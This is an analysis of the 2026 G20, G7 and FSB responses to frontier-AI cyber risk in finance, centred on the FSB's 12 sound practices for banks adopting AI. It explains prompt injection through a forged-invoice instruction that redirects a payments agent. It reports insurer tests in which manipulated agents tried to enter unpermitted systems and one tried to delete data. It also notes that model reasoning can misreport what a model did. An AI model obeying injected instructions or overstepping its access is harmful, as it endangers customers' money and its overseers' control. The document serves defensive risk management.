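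The Asheville statement also emphasizes growth and productivity, but presents AI as much more important. Ministers expected AI to help decide which economies grow fastest, whereas in 2025 they had discussed it together with demographic change. The April 2026 statement does not mention AI, but it is only one paragraph long, too short to be of much use for comparison.

The most useful comparison is with the communiqué that the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (2026) agreed on 19 May. They committed to strengthening the financial sector's preparedness for cyber risk and their own "shared response capabilities" against it. They also reported that their Cyber Expert Group was mapping the cyber security risks and opportunities of AI, "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier AI models". The same paragraph notes a completed exercise in cross-border coordination,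 which is relevant to Bailey's fear of disruption in several countries at once.

The G7 ministers also came closer to Bailey's position on borrowing. They welcomed the FSB's work on hidden leverage and cross-border links among non-bank financial firms, and planned a workshop on private credit. But their language on AI in general was much like the G20's. They welcomed expert discussions of its opportunities and risks, and looked forward to surveys of how businesses were using it. They did not ask for safeguards on the release of models in either their paragraph on cyber security or the one on AI.

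The United States, Britain, Japan and the other G7 members all accepted a G20 statement that does not mention frontier models, although they had agreed on a text that did more than three months before the Asheville meeting.

### Why the wording was mild

The drafts of the statement are not public, so any explanation of why it has no sentence on AI-enabled cyber attacks is partly guesswork. The host's priorities are probably the main reason. The presidency wrote the draft and chose the subjects, and it did not list AI among its priorities. It shaped the text in detail, even getting a mention of "Trump Accounts", an American savings scheme, into the paragraph on financial literacy, so it could surely have proposed a sentence on AI-enabled attacks if it had wanted one.

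The US Treasury still appears to have taken the cyber risk seriously. It had agreed to the G7 wording in May, and Bessent had called in the heads of American banks over Mythos. It seems to have preferred to deal with the risk alongside allies in the G7, and with China in talks between the two presidents, rather than at the G20. A reasonable argument for this is that G7 governments may not want to discuss their banks' weaknesses in front of Russia, which they suspect of sheltering or directing some of the attackers. But a warning that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper reveals no secrets, and Bailey had just published such a warning.

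The late arrival of Bailey's letter explains less. Roland's report on it appeared at 06:00 GMT on 31 August, two in the morning in Asheville, after the deputies had finished their two days of talks, which could well be why the ministers did not cite it. But the subject was already familiar. The G7 members had discussed frontier models in May, and on 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an open letter that there was only "a limited window" in which to strengthen defences. Ministers could therefore have mentioned the risk without relying on Bailey's letter.

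The division of labour with the innovation ministers could explain the silence on model release, which finance ministries seldom control. It cannot explain the gaps on banks' recovery plans, technology suppliers and leverage, which are the responsibility of finance ministers and central bankers. The innovation ministers did not take up release safeguards either. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that they urged countries to avoid rules that would hinder companies' innovation.

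The dispute with China took up time and attention that might have gone to other subjects. But there is no sign that China resisted stronger wording on AI. If it had, the presidency could have kept the wording and recorded the objection in a footnote, as it did with the four paragraphs that China rejected.

Ministers may have had a simpler reason for not mentioning valuations. Finance ministers rarely say in public that shares are too expensive, because investors might take the warning as a reason to sell. Ministers had more reason than usual to be careful that week because bond prices were already falling. Their statement did not mention the bond sell-off either, and Bessent told reporters he did not think the bond markets were in "any kind of dire situation".

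## The FSB's Sound Practices for adopting AI

The only FSB paper on AI named in the Chair's Statement is a set of 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions that use AI. The practices mainly concern harm from an institution's own AI, so they could address only part of what Bailey warned about in August.

### Who asked for the practices and who wrote them

The US presidency asked the FSB for the report, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, oversaw it as chair of the responsible FSB committee. In remarks that RegTech Analyst quotes, she called the final report "a US G20 deliverable" and said FSB members had worked to an accelerated timetable. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the committee's AI workstream. The authority had already brought banks and technology firms together in 2023 to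 study the risks of AI, and that group produced a risk management toolkit in March 2026.

The FSB published the draft on 10 June and gave the public six weeks to comment. It published the final report on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The G20 ministers met in Bangkok the same day. Bailey's October letter had introduced the practices to them three days earlier.

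Bowman made her own preferences public while the consultation was open. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that she favoured lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI and was working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation in banking.

### A menu of practices

The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers institutions a "menu" of practices. The FSB did not intend it to set an international standard, prescribe one approach or influence a firm's choice of technology. Large and closely connected institutions may need stronger practices, while small ones can adapt them or use only those that are relevant. In the draft's most forceful sentence, the FSB "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to refer to the practices. The final version is no more binding. Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board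 sets out 12 'sound practices' for FS firms’ AI*, describes its practices as ones that institutions "should consider".

Voluntary practices can still affect banks. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, predicts that they will influence supervisors and advises institutions to compare their own governance with them. A supervisor could ask a bank why it keeps no list of its AI systems when the FSB considers such a list sound practice, and the bank would have to explain. The FSB also wrote the practices as statements of what institutions do, such as "Financial institutions define clear roles and responsibilities", which a national regulator could turn into rules by adding the word "must".

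### Governance of the whole organisation

Suppose a medium-sized bank wants an AI agent to pay its business customers' invoices. The agent would read each invoice, check it against the customer's orders and send the money. The bank would buy the underlying language model from an AI developer and run the agent on a cloud company's computers.

Under practice 1, the board decides whether the agent fits the bank's strategy and how much risk to accept. It might forbid fully automated decisions in critical areas, which is one of the FSB's examples. It also has to consider the disadvantages of not using AI, since a bank that avoids it may become worse at catching fraud.

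Practice 2 covers who is accountable for the agent. In a common arrangement, the payments department would manage the risk, a separate risk team would challenge the department's judgement, and internal auditors would check both. The FSB considers it essential that testers and auditors are independent of the developers.

Practice 3 is to include AI in the bank's ordinary risk management and keep a record of each use. For the payments agent, the record would list the model it uses, the tasks it may and may not perform, the systems it can reach and the person accountable for it. The FSB found that some large international banks keep these records in dedicated software, while some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. The records would be most valuable in an emergency, such as when a developer announces a serious flaw in a model and the bank needs to find out quickly which of its agents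 use it.

Under Practice 4, the bank should keep learning. If the agent nearly pays an invoice twice and a clerk notices in time, the bank loses no money, but it should still look for the cause and tighten its controls if necessary. It should also train staff to recognise when they are trusting a machine too much.

### From development to retirement

Practices 5 to 10 cover the life cycle of an individual AI system. Under Practice 5, the bank would assess the system's materiality, meaning how much the bank depends on it, and its risk, meaning how much harm it could do. A payments agent that handles 1 percent of invoices is not very material, but its access to customers' money makes it risky. The bank would repeat the assessment before giving the agent more work.

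Under practice 6, the bank considers simpler options when choosing the technology. If most invoices arrive in a standard format, ordinary software might match them to orders more cheaply and predictably than an AI agent.

Practice 7 is about keeping data accurate, complete and secure. Agents make this harder because the data they read can change what they do. Using a technique called prompt injection, a criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account, so the bank has to treat every invoice as a possible attack.

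Under Practice 8, the bank should understand how well it can explain the agent's decisions, and consider other controls where it cannot. A log of each step would show which records the agent opened and when it sent the money, but not necessarily why. A language model can write out its reasoning, but the FSB warns in an annex that the steps it describes may differ from the ones it followed. The bank might respond by testing the agent more heavily or limiting what it can do. Customers may also need to know that AI is involved and how to challenge a decision.

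Practice 9 covers testing before and after the bank starts using the agent. The agent should pay the right supplier the right amount without searching records it does not need. Where possible, the bank sets the acceptable error rate in advance, so nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results.

One case study in the FSB's draft describes a large bank that built a machine learning model for its trading business. In tests, the new model did not consistently beat the existing one, which used no AI, so the bank postponed the switch. This example is more instructive than the draft's many success stories. In one of those, another bank used an agent to propose rules for detecting card fraud, and its fraud losses over half a year were more than 20 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier. Human analysts approved each rule, so the case is a good example of oversight. But the FSB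 does not name the bank, and the figure does not show how much losses would have fallen without the agent.

Practice 10 concerns human oversight, where the payments agent poses the hardest problem. If the agent handles 10,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 42 full-time employees, which could remove most of the reason for having an agent. The FSB suggests requiring human approval only above a certain value. If 4 percent of the payments exceed £5,000 and the bank checks only those, two people can do the work.

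But a criminal who learned the threshold could submit 1,000 forged invoices for £4,900 each. If the agent paid them all, the bank would send out £4.9 million without anyone approving a payment, so it would also need a limit on the daily total. The FSB's examples of controls on payments do not include one, though its general advice to set boundaries for agents would cover it. The FSB also suggests denying agents access to the payment system, so that they prepare payments and a person sends them. This is safer only if the person checks each payment properly. The FSB advises banks to investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends.

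The last stage is retirement, when the bank stops using the agent. The bank has to decide what to do with the agent's data. It also has to remove the agent's access to accounts, because an intruder could use an old login that nobody monitors.

### Cyber risk and outside suppliers

Practice 11 covers attacks on a bank's AI and attacks that use AI. The bank would give the payments agent only the access it needs, so that an attacker who took control of it could not also reach the payroll or the loan records. The bank would also include AI in its cyber exercises and share what it learned with other institutions. The FSB points to a UK library of scenarios for such exercises. In one scenario added in 2026, an attacker uses AI agents to get past an institution's controls, create staff accounts and use them to commit crimes on a large scale.

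The FSB advises institutions to install patches "promptly but securely" and to assess whether they can keep up with attackers. If a bank cannot install a patch yet, the FSB suggests virtual patching, which means detecting and blocking attempts to use the flaw without changing the software itself. This gives the bank time to test the patch, but it is a temporary measure because it stops only the attacks that the blocking system detects.

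Practice 12 covers third-party providers. Before buying the model, the bank would ask the developer about the training data, known weaknesses and security. The contract would require the developer to give notice of changes, because an update could alter how the agent reads invoices. The bank would also prepare for the developer's service to fail by lining up another supplier or keeping enough trained staff to process invoices by hand. If the bank cannot get the information it needs, it can limit the agent to less important work, watch it more closely or decide not to use the model.

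A medium-sized bank may find much of this difficult. It has little bargaining power with a large AI developer, and the developer does not have to follow the FSB's practices. The FSB notes that some jurisdictions require developers to disclose information about their models. Elsewhere, the bank depends on what the developer will agree to in a contract.

### What respondents asked for

The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 published responses from banks such as JPMorgan Chase and UBS, payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard, trade associations, consultancies, technology suppliers and private individuals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. They may have commented through trade associations or asked the FSB not to publish their responses, but the public record contains no direct answer from them on whether they would give banks the information that practice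 12 calls for.

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and securities firms, wrote to Bowman and Ho on 21 July. It welcomed the report but wanted the FSB to keep to general principles, and asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive rules (GFMA (2026)). The concern is reasonable, even though the association's members would bear the cost of such rules. A threshold for human approval that suits one bank's payments agent could be far too high or too low for another's. Agents are also changing so fast that detailed rules might be out of date within a year.

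Some respondents wanted firmer wording. Stephen T, who replied as an individual, accepted the structure of the 12 practices and the principle of proportionality, but proposed five additions to turn aspirations into controls that an examiner could check. One would have institutions test whether they can deactivate their most important or risky agents. The draft lists a "kill switch" as a form of human oversight but does not specifically ask banks to test it. A test would be worthwhile for the payments agent, because stopping it halfway through a batch might leave staff unsure which invoices it had paid.

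MSP Advisory, a consultancy, wanted a similar test for records. For the most important uses of AI, an independent examiner should be able to reconstruct how the bank accepted a risk without help from the people who made the decision. The consultancy also pointed out an inconsistency in the draft. Under practice 3, the FSB suggests logging a model's written reasoning to help explain its outputs, but the annex warns that this reasoning may not match what the model did. MSP Advisory proposed treating the reasoning as "unverified self-report", useful in an investigation but not as proof. Devin, another individual respondent, did not think the FSB had missed any main category of risk, but asked whether it should specify what evidence makes an important AI-assisted decision defensible.

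The two camps are closer than they seem. A firm rule could require a bank to be able to stop its payments agent within five minutes, and to prove this once a year, without specifying how the bank builds the switch. GFMA's objection is much stronger against rules that specify the method.

The FSB had treated unannounced model updates mainly as a lack of transparency between a supplier and its customer. AI Standards Lab warned that if hundreds of banks use the same model, one bad update could make all their agents fail at once, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update made other systems fail in 2024. Better records at each bank would not solve this problem. A bank could follow practice 12 and still be unable to prevent the failure, because the supplier decides when to release the update. Staggered updates would reduce the danger, since the first banks to have trouble could warn the others.

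### What changed in the final version

The final report covers the same 12 subjects in the same order, and the FSB still describes the practices as a flexible framework without binding force, the legal status GFMA wanted. DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk. The firmer responses had asked for more in these areas, but DIGIT does not give the new wording, so it is unclear whether the FSB adopted any of their specific proposals, such as tested deactivation.

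The final report also describes tests at a large life insurance company, which were apparently not in the draft. Testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This supports the FSB's advice to test agents before using them and to restrict their access. If the payments agent had behaved this way in a test, the bank could have fixed or abandoned it before putting customers' money or payment records at risk.

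In June, the FSB noted that it had not developed the practices for the risks of frontier models, as Orrick (2026), a law firm's summary of the consultation, also reports. This limit does not appear in the draft's main chapters, so the FSB may have stated it in material published alongside. In the chapter on cyber risk, the FSB writes that established security measures can be effective even against advanced models. This is consistent with the limit, because security measures can work against threats they were not designed for.

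It is unclear whether the FSB repeated the limit in October. DIGIT's account of the final report does not mention it, and lists AI-enabled cyber attacks among the risks the FSB identified. But even if the FSB dropped the sentence, the limit still holds in substance, because the FSB still addressed the practices to institutions adopting AI and none of the 12 subjects is the release of frontier models.

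### How much of the August letter they could address

The practices would help most with Bailey's request for better vulnerability management. A bank that followed practice 11 would limit what an intruder could reach, patch faster and have a temporary defence while it tested a fix. Much of this would be useful even to a bank that doesn't use AI, but such a bank might not think to read a paper on adopting it. A large bank with a good security team probably does most of this already. The practices could make the biggest difference at institutions that are adopting AI quickly but have not yet adapted their security.

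The practices offer less help with disruption at many firms at once. The FSB recommends sector-wide exercises and suggests that institutions explore joint tests with their AI suppliers, but a single bank cannot organise these or see how many of its competitors depend on the same model. Under practice 12, each institution monitors its own dependence on suppliers, so somebody else, presumably a regulator, would have to combine the results to find out how much of the financial system would stop if one supplier failed.

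The June draft falls well short of the August letter on recovery. It covers backup plans for the loss of an AI supplier and exercises in responding to cyber incidents, but its chapter on cyber risk does not discuss rebuilding a bank's systems from bare metal. The FSB says in that chapter that few AI tools exist for recovering from an incident and that this might be an area for development. An institution would have to consult the FSB's older guidance on cyber incidents for more on recovery. The practices also give governments no way to delay a dangerous model's release.

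The practices do not address Bailey's market warning either, since none covers the price of AI shares or the amount hedge funds borrow to buy them. The FSB identifies a related danger, that institutions relying on the same models or data may behave alike and make a market fall worse. For example, if many funds used the same model to manage risk, its output might lead them all to sell on the same day. A fund that followed all 12 practices could have a well-tested model, complete records and a human approving every sale, and still sell at the same time as the others, because selling might be the right decision for that fund on its own.

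## The October letter, the October meetings and the work still to come

Six weeks after the Asheville meeting, Bailey wrote to the G20 ministers and governors again. The FSB published the letter on 12 October, three days before the ministers and governors met in Bangkok. Bailey still counted AI among the risks to the financial system, but the FSB presented the letter mainly as an account of its own work.

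### The letter of 12 October

Bailey names three risks in the FSB's press release, which Basar reprints: volatile government bond markets, weaknesses in private credit and "risks related to artificial intelligence". The release does not mention cyber attacks, frontier models, technology suppliers or investors who borrow to buy shares. Bailey asks the ministers for "continued vigilance", which is much vaguer than what he asked for in August.

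| Subject | August press release | October press release |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models" | "FSB Chair sets out FSB work on AI and stablecoins" |
| AI as a danger | Frontier models, above all their effect on cyber risk | "Risks related to artificial intelligence", with no detail |
| Model release | Authorities should support safe and responsible release and deployment | No mention |
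| Financial firms | Response, recovery and resilient suppliers | The finished practices for adopting AI |
| Markets | Borrowing, high valuations, concentration and optimism about AI | Government bonds and private credit |

On its *Press Releases* page, the FSB summarises the August release by calling the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern to the financial system". This gives stronger support than the body of the release does to Martin's report that Bailey had ranked this risk first.

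The October letter was milder in tone because it had less room for warnings. The FSB's catalogue of reports to the G20 lists nothing between the April and August letters, so in August Bailey had no new reports to introduce and could use the space for warnings. In October he had to fit several into the same short letter.

The practices for adopting AI were one of them. According to the press release, AI is developing so fast that its safe adoption "will remain an important feature of the FSB's agenda next year". This promise covers the AI that banks and insurers use themselves, so the FSB could keep it without doing anything about attackers or the release of new models.

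Another report concerns public backstops, through which a government or central bank lends a failing bank the cash it can't raise itself while the authorities sell or restructure it. The FSB found that few of its jurisdictions have arranged a backstop in advance that could credibly meet the needs of a large bank. The report isn't about AI, but it is relevant to Bailey's main fear in August, a loss of confidence after a cyber attack. A country without a backstop would be less able to contain the resulting withdrawals.

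Bailey also introduced eight draft principles for modernising financial regulation, a review of how G20 members implement what they have agreed, and a note on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

### The call for release safeguards

The FSB left the call for safe model release out of its public summary of Bailey's message, though in August it had put the call near the top of the press release. The omission does not prove that Bailey had changed his mind, since a press release is only a summary, and his call for testing in the 30 September article suggests that he had not.

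After Asheville, he may have decided that the G20 finance track was the wrong place to press the point and that he should concentrate on work the FSB could finish. But the finance track was his most direct route to governments outside the G7.

### The G20 meeting in Bangkok

The 15 October meeting, chaired by the United States, took place in Thailand because the ministers were already there for the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. These ran from 12 to 18 October and drew more than 19,000 registered participants, according to newswit's *Thailand Makes History as Host* (2026). Thailand later published its own reflections on the week, the "Bangkok Dialogue Notes", which are not a G20 text.

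The fullest accounts of the G20 session come from China. According to the Chinese central bank's summary, published by the business outlet 第一财经 in *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席二十国集团财长和央行行长会议* (2026), the ministers and governors discussed the world economy and financial reform, supported better financial regulation and called for closer coordination of economic policy. The summary records no decision on AI and no endorsement of the FSB's practices, which the ministers had said in Asheville they were looking forward to.

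Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, did raise one of Bailey's warnings. He told the meeting that large swings in some countries' government bond markets and the risk of a fall in AI-related asset prices had made the financial system more fragile. The Asheville statement had not mentioned valuations. Pan's remark does not commit other members, and he risked little by making it, since most of the expensive AI shares are American. Still, it shows that at least one large G20 member was willing to discuss the subject.

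Pan also said that modernising financial regulation did not mean relaxing it, and that it should not leave the system less able to withstand shocks. He was presumably thinking of the eight modernisation principles on which the FSB had opened a consultation the day before. His comment also bears on AI, because a government could use "modernisation" to justify either faster approval of banks' AI systems or closer supervision of the cloud companies they depend on.

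The ministers do not appear to have agreed a communiqué. Neither the central bank nor China's finance ministry mentions one, and China had publicly regretted the lack of a communiqué in Asheville, so it would probably have welcomed one in Bangkok. According to the finance ministry's account in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *蓝佛安出席2026年二十国集团财长和央行行长第三次会议并举行多场双边会见* (2026), Finance Minister Lan Fo'an called for consensus and for respect for each side's reasonable concerns, which suggests that disputes were still open.

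The Chinese accounts do not mention a Chair's Statement either. This omission is weaker evidence, because the United States could have issued a statement without China's agreement, and in April it had waited four days to issue one. But if there was no text from Bangkok, the Asheville statement remained the finance track's most detailed position on AI in 2026.

### The G7's tabletop exercises

The G7 finance ministers and governors also met in Bangkok on 15 October and made a more concrete plan. Katayama announced the next day that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Officials had not set a date for the exercises when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported on them on 17 October.

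In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis without touching real systems. An organiser describes the first signs of trouble and adds new facts as the discussion goes on. The officials decide whom to call, which legal powers to use and what to tell the public.

For example, an organiser might tell officials that an AI model has found a flaw in a payment program that banks in Japan, Britain and the United States all use. Attackers will probably be able to exploit it in five hours. The supplier has a fix, but the banks need eight hours to test it. For the last three hours of testing, each bank has to use the fix before testing is finished, suspend payments or accept the risk of an attack.

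If Japan tells its banks to switch off and Britain tells its banks to carry on, British payments to Japan will pile up unprocessed. The exercise would show whether the two governments discovered this before giving their orders. It might also show that one regulator has no power to order a shutdown, or that the law stops another from naming the banks in trouble. Countries can fix such problems fairly easily if they find them in advance.

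An exercise of this kind cannot show whether a bank's backups work. If an official says that a bank would restore its records in two days, nobody at the table can check, because that requires a technical test of bare-metal recovery. The organisers also write the scenario, so a smooth exercise is weak evidence that governments are ready, though a bad one shows them what to repair.

The G7's Cyber Expert Group had already simulated a large cyber attack across several member countries. It finished that exercise on 18 May, the day before the G7 ministers agreed their communiqué. An exercise on AI would differ mainly in giving officials less time to decide. It could also test any criteria the G7 agrees for choosing which flaws to fix first, the problem Katayama had raised in July.

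It is unclear whether banks, cloud companies or AI developers will take part. Without them, finance officials would have to guess how quickly a supplier could produce a fix. China, Singapore and Switzerland are outside the G7, although their banks may run the same software.

### The FSB's plenary in Basel

The FSB's Plenary met in Basel on 16 and 17 November. Its members said the arrival of advanced AI models had increased risks to the financial system, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They also expected AI to bring large gains in productivity and growth.

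This gave Bailey's August warning broader support, because the Plenary decides by consensus, whereas a chair's letter is one person's message. In a note to editors, the FSB said that members use different words for AI, including "super intelligence". The US government prefers that term, so the FSB perhaps added the note to let every member recognise its own policy in the text.

The FSB's members, who include the G20's own financial authorities, had discussed the danger before Bailey wrote to the G20 in August. At their London meeting on 1 June, they noted that frontier models could sharply increase cyber risk and that hasty or careless patching could spread problems.

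On markets, the Plenary shifted its attention to the companies building AI. It warned that they were issuing debt very quickly, and that some might struggle to repay it, or default, if AI revenues or valuations fell short. A year earlier, at their Riyadh meeting, the members had worried about a sudden fall in the prices of AI-related securities. In August Bailey had concentrated on investors who borrow to buy shares. The companies' debts also expose lenders who own no AI shares.

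The members also discussed a public consultation on indicators of how vulnerable leveraged trades in government bonds are. These indicators would help supervisors monitor the bond market risk Bailey had warned about, because they could compare funds across countries before those funds had to sell. The indicators would be less useful for monitoring leveraged share funds or momentum investors, the borrowers he had added to his list in August.

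### What became of the August promises

In August the FSB said that it would consider what it could do about frontier AI within its mandate, and that it was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. By 5 December 2026 it had published no paper on defensive use. The newest AI papers on its *Financial Innovation* page are the final practices and a summary of the consultation responses.

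Three months is a short time for an international study, so the FSB has not necessarily abandoned this one. Even the practices, which members prepared on an accelerated timetable, took four months to go from public draft to final version.

The study would have to address practical questions. A bank that wants a model to search its software for flaws has to give the model access to that software, which may not be safe on an outside developer's servers. The bank also has to check the model's findings. If the model reports 1,000 possible flaws and each takes a specialist two hours to check, a team of ten working 40 hours a week would need five weeks. Attackers who run the same search but look only for the one flaw they need could finish much sooner. Common guidance on which findings to check first would help, especially for small banks that cannot afford ten specialists.

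In Basel the members discussed further work on AI in three areas: operational resilience, fraud, and possible updates to older FSB papers. 日本時事新聞 reports these as topics of discussion, not approved projects. The resilience work could include defensive uses of AI. The updates could include the FSB's toolkit on recovering from cyber incidents, and so cover rebuilding systems from bare metal, which the new practices leave out.

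| Work | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Practices for adopting AI | Finished on 15 October; the FSB will revise them if necessary |
| G7 simulation of a large cyber attack | Finished on 18 May |
| Principles for modernising regulation | In draft; consultation opened on 14 October |
| G7 tabletop exercises on AI | Announced on 16 October without a date |
| FSB work programme for 2027 | Announced for early 2027 |
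| FSB work on AI and resilience, AI and fraud, and older papers | Discussed in November |
| FSB guidance on using frontier models for defence | Under examination since August; nothing published |
| Worldwide safeguards on model release | Requested in August; no FSB or G20 project announced |

The FSB hosted a roundtable in the early autumn on how public authorities and private firms could prepare together for serious operational disruptions, according to its *Press* page. The topic is close to Bailey's request that firms prepare for disruption at many institutions at once. But the FSB (2026) had already included such collaboration in its work programme for the year, so the roundtable was probably not a response to the August letter.

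A review of the FSB's crisis work could be more important. Andrea Enria, a former chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, leads the group in charge of it. The Plenary agreed in Basel that future crisis planning should follow more closely from the weaknesses the FSB identifies, and that authorities should coordinate better at every stage of a crisis. If the FSB applies this to its own warning about advanced models, it will have to plan for banks losing their records as well as for banks losing money. The members have so far agreed only on the direction of this work.

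### The 2027 programme and the Miami summit

The FSB's priorities for 2027 are AI, global stablecoins, non-bank finance, and cheaper, faster cross-border payments. Its detailed programme should show whether the AI work goes beyond safe adoption.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and in Basel the members discussed which reports the FSB might deliver to it. Britain could ask for one on frontier models and recovery from cyber attacks, just as the United States asked for the report on adopting AI. As of early December, such a request was only a possibility. Bailey's first term as FSB chair runs until the middle of 2028, so he would oversee the report.

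Before that, President Trump is due to host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. There is little public indication of how much time they will give to AI or whether they will discuss its risks to the financial system. In Bangkok, Lan asked the other members to help the United States make the summit a success and to aim for balanced, practical results, but he did not name AI as a subject.

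Bailey could have raised cyber attacks and model release directly with the G20 leaders, as FSB chairs sometimes do. He wrote to them in November 2025, before their last summit, but by early December 2026 the FSB had not listed a letter for the Miami summit.
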